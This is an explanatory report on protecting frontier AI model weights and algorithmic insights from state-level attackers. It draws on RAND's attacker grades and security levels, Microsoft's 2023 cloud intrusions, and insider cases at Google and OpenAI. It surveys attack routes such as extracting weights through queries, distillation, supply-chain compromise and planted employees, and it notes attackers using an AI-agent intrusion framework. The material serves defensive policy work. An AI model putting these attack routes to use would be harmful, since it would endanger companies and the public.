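# Government and private security for frontier AI: where companies fall short of state-level attackers, and what governments could add

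## What AI companies must protect, and from whom

Frontier AI companies, which develop AI models at or near the highest current capability, hold files and know-how that foreign intelligence services have reason to want. Most of these companies are American, and each is largely responsible for its own security. Judging by public evidence, their defences work better against criminals than against states. Governments have long protected secrets of comparable value by investigating the people who will handle them and listening to adversaries' communications, using means that no company has. How to divide the work between company and state is a policy question that depends largely on which attacks a company can't reasonably be expected to stop alone.

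*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) provides a shared vocabulary for that question. The report, from RAND, a non-profit research organisation in California, grades attackers from one to five, grades defences to match, and lists the ways an attacker might steal a model.

### Weights and insights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored in files that run to terabytes for the largest models. Nevo and colleagues focus on defending the weights because they contain the results of all the expensive work of developing a model. They cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. They use an estimate that running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides the files, a thief needs only computers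 to run them on and the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the restrictions and monitoring that its developer imposes on customers.

An attacker needs only one copy of a model's weights, and a leaked copy can't be recovered. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its day had leaked by 2024, and arguably two had. The candidates are models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

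The size of the files helps the defender. Transferring a terabyte takes about eleven and a half days at one megabyte a second, and under three hours at a hundred. A company that caps the speed at which data can leave the machines holding the weights therefore has more time to notice a theft. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap in practice, and others thought it ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use.

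Algorithmic insights have no such bulk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up, defines them as new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was one before its inventors published it. A method for cleaning training data or for running a finished model on fewer chips can also be one. The same insight may exist as code on a laptop, in a design document and in the heads of the people who worked it out. Participants in a May 2025 RAND workshop in San Francisco thought that an idea as consequential as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

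Stolen weights give the thief a working model, which is valuable only while it stays useful, whereas a stolen insight improves every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had obtained this method before publication could have made each of its own later models markedly more usable. The same paper also cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A country short of advanced chips can therefore make up part of the shortage with better methods.

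This advantage depends on what the thief already has. A group without chips, data and engineers could do little with a training recipe except sell it. States with capable AI industries would gain the most from buying one, and they are also the attackers best equipped to steal it. Experts disagree about whether the wide spread of such insights is harmful on balance, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which ones should be kept secret.

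### Five grades of attacker

Nevo and colleagues call the attacker's grade its operational capacity, or OC. They define each grade by the resources behind a single operation.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers |
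| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | Leading state groups, in standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

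The grades mark points on a continuum. From OC3 to OC4, the budget grows only tenfold, but the attacker also has a state behind it, so its officers need not fear arrest at home and their colleagues can tap communications cables. Its staff also include people who recruit agents and people who enter buildings. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and a handful at OC5.

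### Thirty-eight ways to the weights

Nevo and colleagues list 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal a model's weights, in nine classes. In most cases an attacker needs only one that works to compromise a company, so strong defenses against one class do not make up for weak defenses against another.

The most familiar class of attack is running unauthorised code on the victim's machines. In an operation known as Triangulation, attackers put spyware on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky using four zero-days, which are flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. A second class is taking over genuine credentials. The intruder who breached the password manager LastPass exploited an old flaw in media software on an employee's home computer to record the employee's password. A third class undermines the access controls themselves. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned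 Crypto AG, a maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products. A fourth class bypasses the controls by looking for a neglected copy of the data. RAND gives the example of a Heathrow Airport employee who dropped a USB drive in the street. The drive was unencrypted and held details of the airport's patrols and cameras.

One class of attack exists only for AI. Researchers have extracted part of the weights of several OpenAI models by sending queries through the ordinary customer interface. RAND puts distillation in the same class. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which transfers capability without copying weights.

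The remaining classes of attack use physical devices, the supply chain and people. An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside, slows attackers but does not always stop them. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware, all with suspected state links, that crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years. A $180 USB cable, left where an employee will plug it in, can give an outsider full control of a device. In one supply-chain attack, someone replaced a component in test versions of PyTorch, the widely used machine-learning software, with a malicious package that extracted data from the machines that installed it. An intelligence service can also bribe or blackmail insiders, or plant its own.

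### One route, worked through

RAND calls the last of these methods candidate placement, in which the attacker gets its own person hired. Nevo and colleagues score each route for each grade of attacker from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). Candidate placement scores 1 at OC3, 3 (40 to 60 per cent) at OC4 and 5 at OC5. A crime syndicate can bribe an existing employee, which scores 4 (60 to 80 per cent) at OC3, but it presumably lacks the patience and the cover stories to produce a convincing researcher and wait for years.

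The scores refer to one operation against one average technology company with only basic defences. An operation succeeds if the planted employee brings the attacker closer to the weights, and stealing them may take several more steps. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success overall. If a state makes three independent attempts on the same company, each with an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent.

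Nevo and colleagues also use the scores to assign countermeasures to security levels. If a route scores above 1 for a grade of attacker, they count it as feasible and place the matching measures at the lowest level meant to face that attacker. Companies therefore plan for planted employees only from the fourth level, which includes an advanced insider-threat programme and occasional tests of staff integrity. The cut-off of 1 is lenient, because that score can still mean a one-in-five chance of success, and five independent attempts at those odds would succeed at least once about two times in three.

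Some other routes, as Nevo and colleagues scored them:

| Route | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks, including TEMPEST | 1 | 2 | 3 |

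TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and shielding of electromagnetic and other emissions that leak information from equipment. Few experts think anyone could read terabytes of model weights from these emissions, because the channel is too slow, but an attacker could pick up the short key that decrypts the weights.

Nine of the 38 routes score 1 for every attacker below OC4 and more than 1 for a state. (Nevo and colleagues say eight in one chapter and about a dozen in their summary, but the table has nine.) Besides the planted employee, the nine include armed break-ins, backdoors hidden in security products, and pressure on a company through an organisation that has leverage over it.

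All of these figures are expert judgements, not measurements. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people, including six government information security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and each published score is a rounded impression of where opinion centred. Views converged on OC1 to OC3 but varied widely on OC4 and OC5, and the case for government help depends on those two.

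The table is a reasonable guide to which attacks require a state, but its estimates of how often they would succeed are unreliable and could be too low or too high. Many of the national security experts mentioned that the vast majority of the top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a list of known cases understates what states do. A state also pays for a tool once and uses it many times, so its next attack costs less than it appears to. However, the estimates are for a hypothetical victim with weaker defences than a frontier AI company ought to have, and attacks on a better-defended company should succeed less often.

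### The attacker for whom commercial security is designed

A company that sells access to a model over the internet has to keep the model online. It buys most of its software and cloud services from outside suppliers. RAND thinks this is wise at the lower security levels, because a company that writes its own security tools is more likely to add vulnerabilities than to remove them. The company also installs security updates quickly, requires a second proof of identity at login, pays outsiders who report flaws, and keeps a team ready to respond when it detects an intrusion. These practices make up most of RAND's first two security levels, SL1 and SL2.

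SL2 measures are suited to an OC2 attacker, a professional with a few weeks and $10,000 who tries many targets and prefers the easy ones. RAND excludes insiders from the threats that SL2 addresses, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Each of these habits leaves a gap that a state can exploit. Quick updating fixes only the flaws that someone has reported, and RAND cites an earlier study of its own in which the median zero-day stayed unknown to outsiders for five years after its discovery. States can also collect such flaws in bulk. RAND points to a Chinese law that requires people who find a flaw to tell the state before they tell the product's maker. Several layers of protection may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty can break through the layers one after another, including the monitoring software meant to detect the attack.

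Detecting intruders after they enter is less effective against states that steal model weights, because the theft is complete once a copy has left, and most state intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND. Detection works well when the intruder needs time to do damage, as a ransomware attacker does to encrypt a whole network.

### What the higher levels require

RAND's third level, SL3, should stop crime syndicates and insiders. At this level, a company assumes that someone hostile is already inside, or has studied the system longer than its builders have. It keeps all copies of the weights on a few restricted systems, which authorised staff can reach only through a narrow software interface that makes copying hard. More than one person must approve sensitive actions, and an intruder has to defeat two independent layers of security. An elite outside team with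 access to the company's designs and code regularly attacks it.

SL4 is meant to stop standard operations by states, and it raises the number of security layers to four. At critical points, the company no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware. It isolates the storage of the weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and shields the equipment against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks. It also uses confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while working on them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this step is valuable, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. The company also vets its investors and gives its security team the authority to resist pressure from other departments.

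RAND says the lower levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, but only that an SL5 system could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations of the strongest states. An intruder would have to get through eight independent layers of security. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers, and nobody enters unsupervised. Hardware and software come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source, and engineers prove mathematically that key hardware components behave as specified. Protection matches what the US government requires for Top Secret material in its most restricted compartments. If a critical system fails, staff may not connect an outside device to find the fault.

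In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. They gave five years as an example of how long the missing measures might take to develop and deploy, and doubted that the work would start unless someone asked for it. A draft technical standard for SL5 has since appeared. The RAND report also listed eight urgent steps, such as cutting the number of people with access to the weights and starting insider-threat programmes. Most of these were feasible within about a year, and the frontier companies had not yet fully carried them out.

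The experts disagreed about whether all this is necessary, including whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Some told RAND that SL3 would hold against every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, a company with enough money and discipline can defend itself without a government. The second group's view implies that even a state's help would only raise the attacker's costs. RAND's scale is a compromise between these views, which came from people who had seen different evidence, some of it secret.

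Insights are harder to protect than weights at every security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways attackers could obtain them. Six of these, such as getting a former employee to talk or reading a screen over someone's shoulder, have no counterpart for weights. Their experts worried most about human intelligence, which means recruiting and questioning people. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that nobody holds all of it. At the fourth level of their parallel scale, encryption separates the compartments, and a planted employee should learn the contents of only one.

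At their fifth level, researchers would handle the most sensitive insights only in shielded, isolated facilities. They would need a government security clearance or an equivalent check, accept limits on travel, and perhaps live on site. No one could belong to more than one of the top compartments, which would make it harder to combine ideas, and progress in the field often comes from doing so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a company could reach the third level within a recognisable corporate structure, as some defence contractors do, but that anything higher would probably need a partnership with the national security community. Experts from intelligence and commercial cybersecurity agreed that the physical measures are expensive. Those from intelligence mostly considered them essential against states, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the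 money.

### Powers that only a state has

Some of the nine routes that only states can use have a defence that a rich company could buy, such as guards against an armed break-in or hardware that resists tampering. For others the remedy is itself a state power. The planted employee is the clearest case: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard cleared personnel as the more direct defence, though an imperfect one, and a company cannot grant a clearance. The main powers that a company lacks are these:

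- **Signals intelligence:** a state can intercept foreign communications and may learn of an operation before the target does.
- **Clearance investigations:** its investigators can check a candidate against police and intelligence files that no employer may see.
- **Counterintelligence:** it can identify foreign intelligence officers, watch them, and recruit them or feed them false material.
- **Arrest and prosecution:** a company can dismiss a spy, and a state can imprison one.
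- **Lawful counter-attack:** US law forbids a company to break into an attacker's computers, while authorised agencies may do so.
- **Secret technical standards:** agencies can design protection around attacks that the public does not yet know about.
- **Diplomacy:** a government can expel officials, impose sanctions or negotiate limits with the state behind the attack.

Outsiders can easily underrate the value of secret technical knowledge. By 1974 IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, and found that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, already knew of it. RAND recounts that the agency used the method to strengthen the national encryption standard and told no one why. Academics discovered it in the late 1980s. American agencies also knew of TEMPEST attacks from the Second World War, but the first unclassified paper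 on them appeared in 1985. A company that relied on published research would not have known to defend against either kind of attack until the 1980s.

A government can also use the same powers against companies on its own soil. Nevo and colleagues mostly assume that a state attacker is foreign and works in secret, but they warn that a company will find its weights much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using such powers on domestic targets.

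## State hackers in Microsoft's cloud

Money and skilled staff do not seem to be enough to keep states out. Microsoft has both, and it sells security software, tracks foreign hacking groups itself and has more than a billion customers. Yet in 2023 a group linked to China read email that Microsoft hosts for governments, and a group linked to Russia read the email of Microsoft's own executives.

Most public knowledge of the Chinese intrusion comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a Department of Homeland Security panel of federal officials and private security experts. It relied on voluntary cooperation, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

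### A consumer key that opened government mailboxes

When someone signs in to a cloud service, an identity system checks the password, issues a token (a digital pass that names the user) and signs it with a secret key. A service such as email checks the signature and opens the mailbox without asking for the password again. Anyone who holds the signing key can forge tokens for other users, and neither a strong password nor a second proof of identity at login will stop them.

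The Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had such a key. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. It should not have worked on organisations' accounts, which use a separate identity system with its own keys. But customers had asked for one place where software could look up the valid keys of both systems, and Microsoft built this without properly updating the code that checks tokens. As a result, Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, accepted signatures from either kind of key.

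The key was also out of date. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. Its system for organisations replaced keys automatically, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and only infrequently. They stopped altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, and Microsoft had no alarm to alert staff to the age of the remaining keys. The old key and the faulty check together gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

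The group used this access sparingly, perhaps to avoid detection. The Board counted 22 victim organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and a congressman, Don Bacon. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the accounts belonged to people preparing the secretary of state's visit to Beijing that June.

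### The customer that noticed

The State Department was the first victim to discover the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail. The next day an alert they had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, went off several times. The alert compared the applications opening each mailbox with those that normally opened it. It had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft.

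The alert depended on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft sold only as part of a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had bought it, and few organisations that had the log analysed it in detail. On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim. Microsoft then switched on the fuller logging but could not supply records for the weeks Commerce most needed.

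Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised devices. Following Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, but this did not help the investigation. Microsoft's investigators did not realise until 26 June that someone was forging tokens. After Microsoft invalidated the key, Storm-0558 almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing.

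Microsoft has never established how or when the group got the key. Its investigators worked through 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* offered a probable explanation: a consumer signing system crashed in 2021, a snapshot of its memory captured the key, and the snapshot ended up on the corporate network, where the group could reach it.

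Soon after publishing this account, Microsoft realised it had found no snapshot containing the key. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. The company had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believe a supplier has found a flaw will assume the supplier has also fixed it.

Storm-0558 had already broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through the laptop of an engineer from Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had bought the previous year. Microsoft believes that the group had compromised the laptop before the purchase. The group looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the stolen key but has no direct evidence. No one has established whether the group took other keys.

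### A test account with only a password

The Russian group, Midnight Blizzard, is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to the US and British governments. In January 2024, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the group had broken into its corporate email in late November 2023. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January, six or seven weeks after it began.

The intruders got in by password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts. According to Microsoft's technical report, they avoided notice by making few attempts on a limited number of accounts and routing those attempts through home internet connections. One old test account had no multifactor authentication, so a correct password was enough to open it.

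The group used that account to reach an old test application that had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems. It created more applications and used the old one to grant them a role that can open mailboxes. It then read mail from what Microsoft called a very small percentage of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and security and legal staff. At first it was looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard.

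In its January notice, Microsoft said it had no evidence that Midnight Blizzard had reached source code, customer environments or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had since used information from the stolen emails to get into source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained passwords or similar secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. The group's password spraying increased as much as tenfold between January and February.

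The stolen mail included correspondence with federal agencies. In April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, issued an emergency directive (CISA, 2024). It ordered agencies to analyse the stolen emails, reset compromised credentials and secure their most powerful accounts in Microsoft's cloud.

### Avoidable lapses or unavoidable compromise

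The Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It identified several ordinary engineering practices that would have changed the outcome. If Microsoft had replaced its keys on schedule, the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023. Checking tokens correctly would have kept the intruders out of every organisation's mail. If Microsoft had compared incoming tokens with a record of those it had issued, it probably could have stopped the attack or discovered it without the State Department's help.

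Other cloud companies already took such precautions. After Chinese hackers broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies in 2009, Google rebuilt its identity system to keep a record of each credential it issued, as far as possible. Amazon's design derives signing keys that each authorise only one action. At least one major provider was already using each of the practices that the Board recommended. The Board blamed Microsoft's failure to adopt them on a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority.

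The Russian case supports the same view. Requiring a second proof of identity at login is among the most basic measures on RAND's scale of security levels. Microsoft says its current policy would have required this for the test account if staff had set the account up in 2024.

The opposing view is that a patient state will find some lapse in any system as large and old as Microsoft's. Security researchers have followed Storm-0558's activity for more than 20 years, and investigators connect the group to the 2009 attacks and to the theft of login secrets from the security company RSA in 2011. The group had years to learn how identity systems work, while Microsoft had to maintain consumer identity infrastructure designed more than two decades earlier. Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, on 2 November 2023, but Midnight Blizzard got in later that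 month.

The more systems a company has, the more likely it is that at least one is misconfigured. If a company has 1,000 old systems, and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correctly configured, the chance that all 1,000 are correct is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. An attacker who keeps looking will probably find a mistake, even though each mistake was avoidable.

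Later events give this view some support. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Rob Joyce, who sat on the Board as the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, credited Microsoft with significant effort to clear out old technology. In November 2026, however, Cybernews' *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* reported a flaw in a service that monitors customers' identity systems. The flaw exposed administrators' email addresses and details of how customers' systems were set up, but no passwords or keys. Nobody has publicly attributed the breach to a state.

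The Board's comparison with other providers rested largely on what those companies told it about their own designs, and nobody tested whether Storm-0558 could have defeated those designs. Nobody can show that better key storage would have prevented the theft while the method is unknown.

Still, the Board's argument is the stronger one about damage. A company of Microsoft's size may not be able to prevent every entry, but it can limit how much one mistake exposes. If each customer had had its own signing key, the theft of one key would have exposed only one customer. An old test account should not give access to the chief lawyers' email, however skilled the person who guesses its password. A company can set both limits without a government. They cost money and sometimes reduce reliability, so a company that sells uptime has reason to put them off, as Microsoft did after the outage in 2021.

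### What the government added

The most useful government contribution in 2023 came from the State Department, acting as a Microsoft customer. It detected Storm-0558 without secret intelligence, by paying for a log and writing its own alerts based on three years' experience with unusual mailbox access. A rich company could detect intrusions the same way.

Other help did depend on state powers. Within a week of the first alert, the government used legal process to get a copy of a disk from the American company whose server the intruders had rented. The disk revealed more about what they had tried and led the State Department to another compromised account. The FBI traced the owners of nearly all the affected accounts and had its field offices contact them, because some victims had mistaken Microsoft's warnings for spam. Microsoft recognised Storm-0558's infrastructure, and the FBI used the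 company's evidence to strengthen the attribution.

Without the inquiry, the public might still believe the story about the memory snapshot. Journalists and customers couldn't have questioned Microsoft's engineers for months, or compared their answers with those of Amazon, Google and Oracle.

The government did not stop either intrusion, and the Board mentions no warning from an intelligence agency before the State Department's alerts went off. Federal agencies approve cloud services through a programme called FedRAMP, but the Board found that the government's existing rules did not consistently require providers to handle keys and tokens securely. It recommended that CISA ask the major providers every year which of the better practices they followed, and publish the answers.

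The Board could not follow this up because on 20 January 2025 the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, saying it wanted to eliminate misuse of resources. Former members could reapply. The Board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign against at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Four Democratic senators asked for the Board's return in May 2025, according to GovExec's *Senators urge DHS to reinstate disbanded cyber review board* (2025), but there is no clear public sign that the department has re-established it.

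CISA, which had funded and run the Board, also shrank. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* cites figures from a November 2026 congressional hearing showing that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. The White House said CISA had added more than 200 people and would hire more than 400 more in the coming months.

### A faster attack through a supplier

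State attacks on cloud customers have since become faster. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (October 2026) attributes a break-in at ConnectWise, which makes software that IT firms use to manage their clients' systems, to a Chinese-aligned group called Storm-0940. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out an intrusion from reconnaissance to data theft with little human help.

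The group targeted hundreds of organisations. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* reports that in several cases the group went from first targeting to privileged control of cloud systems in under three hours. Microsoft said that the attack did not result from a flaw or breach in its own systems, that most attempts failed, and that a successful sign-in did not prove data theft. It did not say how many customers the group had compromised.

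The group got in by abusing trust between companies. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*, its password spraying caused more than 151,000 failed logins at eight organisations and, as far as Microsoft could see, no successful ones. The group also used stolen credentials belonging to a ConnectWise backup application. Customers had already given that application access to their Microsoft accounts, so it could sign in without anyone entering a password.

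### An AI company as a tenant

AI companies rent much of the computing on which they train and serve their models, so weaknesses in a cloud provider's security expose them too. The Board warned that an attacker who compromises a cloud provider can quickly be able to compromise its customers' data and networks. The key stolen from Microsoft could also have given access to other applications that trusted its signature, including some from other companies, although Microsoft is confident that Storm-0558 used it only for email.

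Neither intrusion is publicly known to have reached a model's weights. Whether a forged token would give access to the storage that holds them depends on how the AI company has set it up. If the storage relies on the cloud provider to verify users' identities, the forger gets whatever access the impersonated employee has. The company can encrypt the files with keys that the provider doesn't hold, or require approval through a separate system. But a model has to be decrypted to run, usually on the provider's machines, so the company still depends partly on the provider's security unless those machines support confidential computing.

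The delay before detection would matter more for model weights than for diplomatic mail. The first known access in 2023 came a month before the State Department's alert. At one megabyte a second, an intruder could copy about 2.7 terabytes in 31 days, which may be enough for a whole model. An AI company could shorten that delay by writing its own alerts, as the State Department did, instead of waiting for the provider's.

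Algorithmic insights are easier to steal this way than model weights. Midnight Blizzard stole Microsoft emails and accessed some of the company's code repositories. An intruder with the same access to an AI company could learn a great deal about its methods without accessing the machines that hold the weights.

An AI company also can't easily judge how secure its cloud provider is. Providers do not always disclose flaws that they can fix without the customer's help, and no single customer can inspect how a provider guards its signing keys. The federal government has more leverage because it is a large customer and can write conditions into its contracts. The Board wanted the government to use those contracts to make providers report every suspected intrusion by state hackers.

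## Insiders at Google and OpenAI

An employee already has a badge and a login, and so doesn't need to steal or forge access as the hackers who got into Microsoft's systems did. Security specialists call the harm such a person can do an insider threat. Two engineers have faced federal charges in San Francisco over frontier AI companies' secrets. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, formerly of Google, and he is appealing. Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial. Prosecutors have not accused either man of stealing model weights or of acting on a government's orders.

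### A year of copying at Google

Ding came to the United States from China in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files he took described Google's own AI chips, the software that runs thousands of them as one supercomputer, and a custom networking card. A rival couldn't run a model from such files but could use them to build a better machine for training its own models, so they are more like algorithmic insights than weights.

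According to the indictment announced in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024), Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. This helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the new files no longer resembled the originals. He uploaded files from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the first indictment. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) added charges of economic espionage, and prosecutors now put the number above 1,000.

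Within weeks of the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. He did not tell Google about either, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern scanned his badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work.

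According to the indictment, Google caught Ding in two stages. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded files to a second personal account while he was in China. When an investigator questioned him on 8 December, Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and later that month he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The company then locked his laptop, searched his network activity history and found that he had been copying files for a year.

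That was about 19 months after the first upload and almost eight months after the last. Google had kept the records that exposed him, but nobody had searched them for such uploads until news came from outside the company. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

### What the court accepted

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice said he had stolen thousands of pages for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. Economic espionage is the more serious crime, carrying up to 15 years in prison per count. It requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The government need not have asked for the theft, and the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, had refused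 to dismiss the charges on that ground, Courthouse News reported.

In August 2026 Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would. Prosecutors had relied on Ding's application to a state-backed talent programme in Shanghai. According to the US Department of Justice, he wrote in it that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. But Ding applied in late 2023, and he had copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023. The timing was part of the reason for the ruling, because the judge was asking what Ding intended when he copied them.

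The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months. Chhabria called the theft systematic and brazen. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

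The government then turned to sanctions, which do not require a jury. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, as MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions covered five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he could not shake the feeling that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Ding was still convicted of theft, but the outcome shows how hard it is to prove a link to a state in open court, even when the defendant has written that his company would serve national goals. A sentence of less than a year is also a modest deterrent for someone who expects to make a fortune abroad.

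### A recorder behind the television

Alfozan is a Saudi citizen who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked at Meta for five years. He has been a US permanent resident since 2020, and OpenAI hired him in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, a team that searches the company's offices for listening devices found one in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

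OpenAI called the device sophisticated, and its contents were encrypted. It was also a hobbyist's circuit board that sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). RAND's amateur attacker, with a budget of $1,000, could buy forty of them but lacks a way into the room. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room either, but he worked in the building.

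The company did the early investigation. It examined the device, reviewed footage from nearby corridors (the room itself had no camera) and used its own AI models to work out who had planted it. Logs of an internal AI assistant showed Alfozan asking where executives met and when outside partners would visit. The complaint also cites questions put to a chatbot, through an account linked to his wife, about building an audio recorder and encrypting its memory card. Some included the device's MAC address, which identifies a specific piece of network hardware, according to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*.

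OpenAI then called the FBI, and they agreed to time his dismissal so that it would not disrupt the investigation. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, reports that OpenAI put Alfozan on leave, cut off his network access, took back his equipment and restricted where he could go. Yet on 5 October a newly installed camera in the conference room filmed him looking behind the television. At about the same time, security staff found a second, similar recorder in a bag he had left in another room. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security. It may have been, but investigators may also have been willing to wait and see who came back, since the new camera was in place. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

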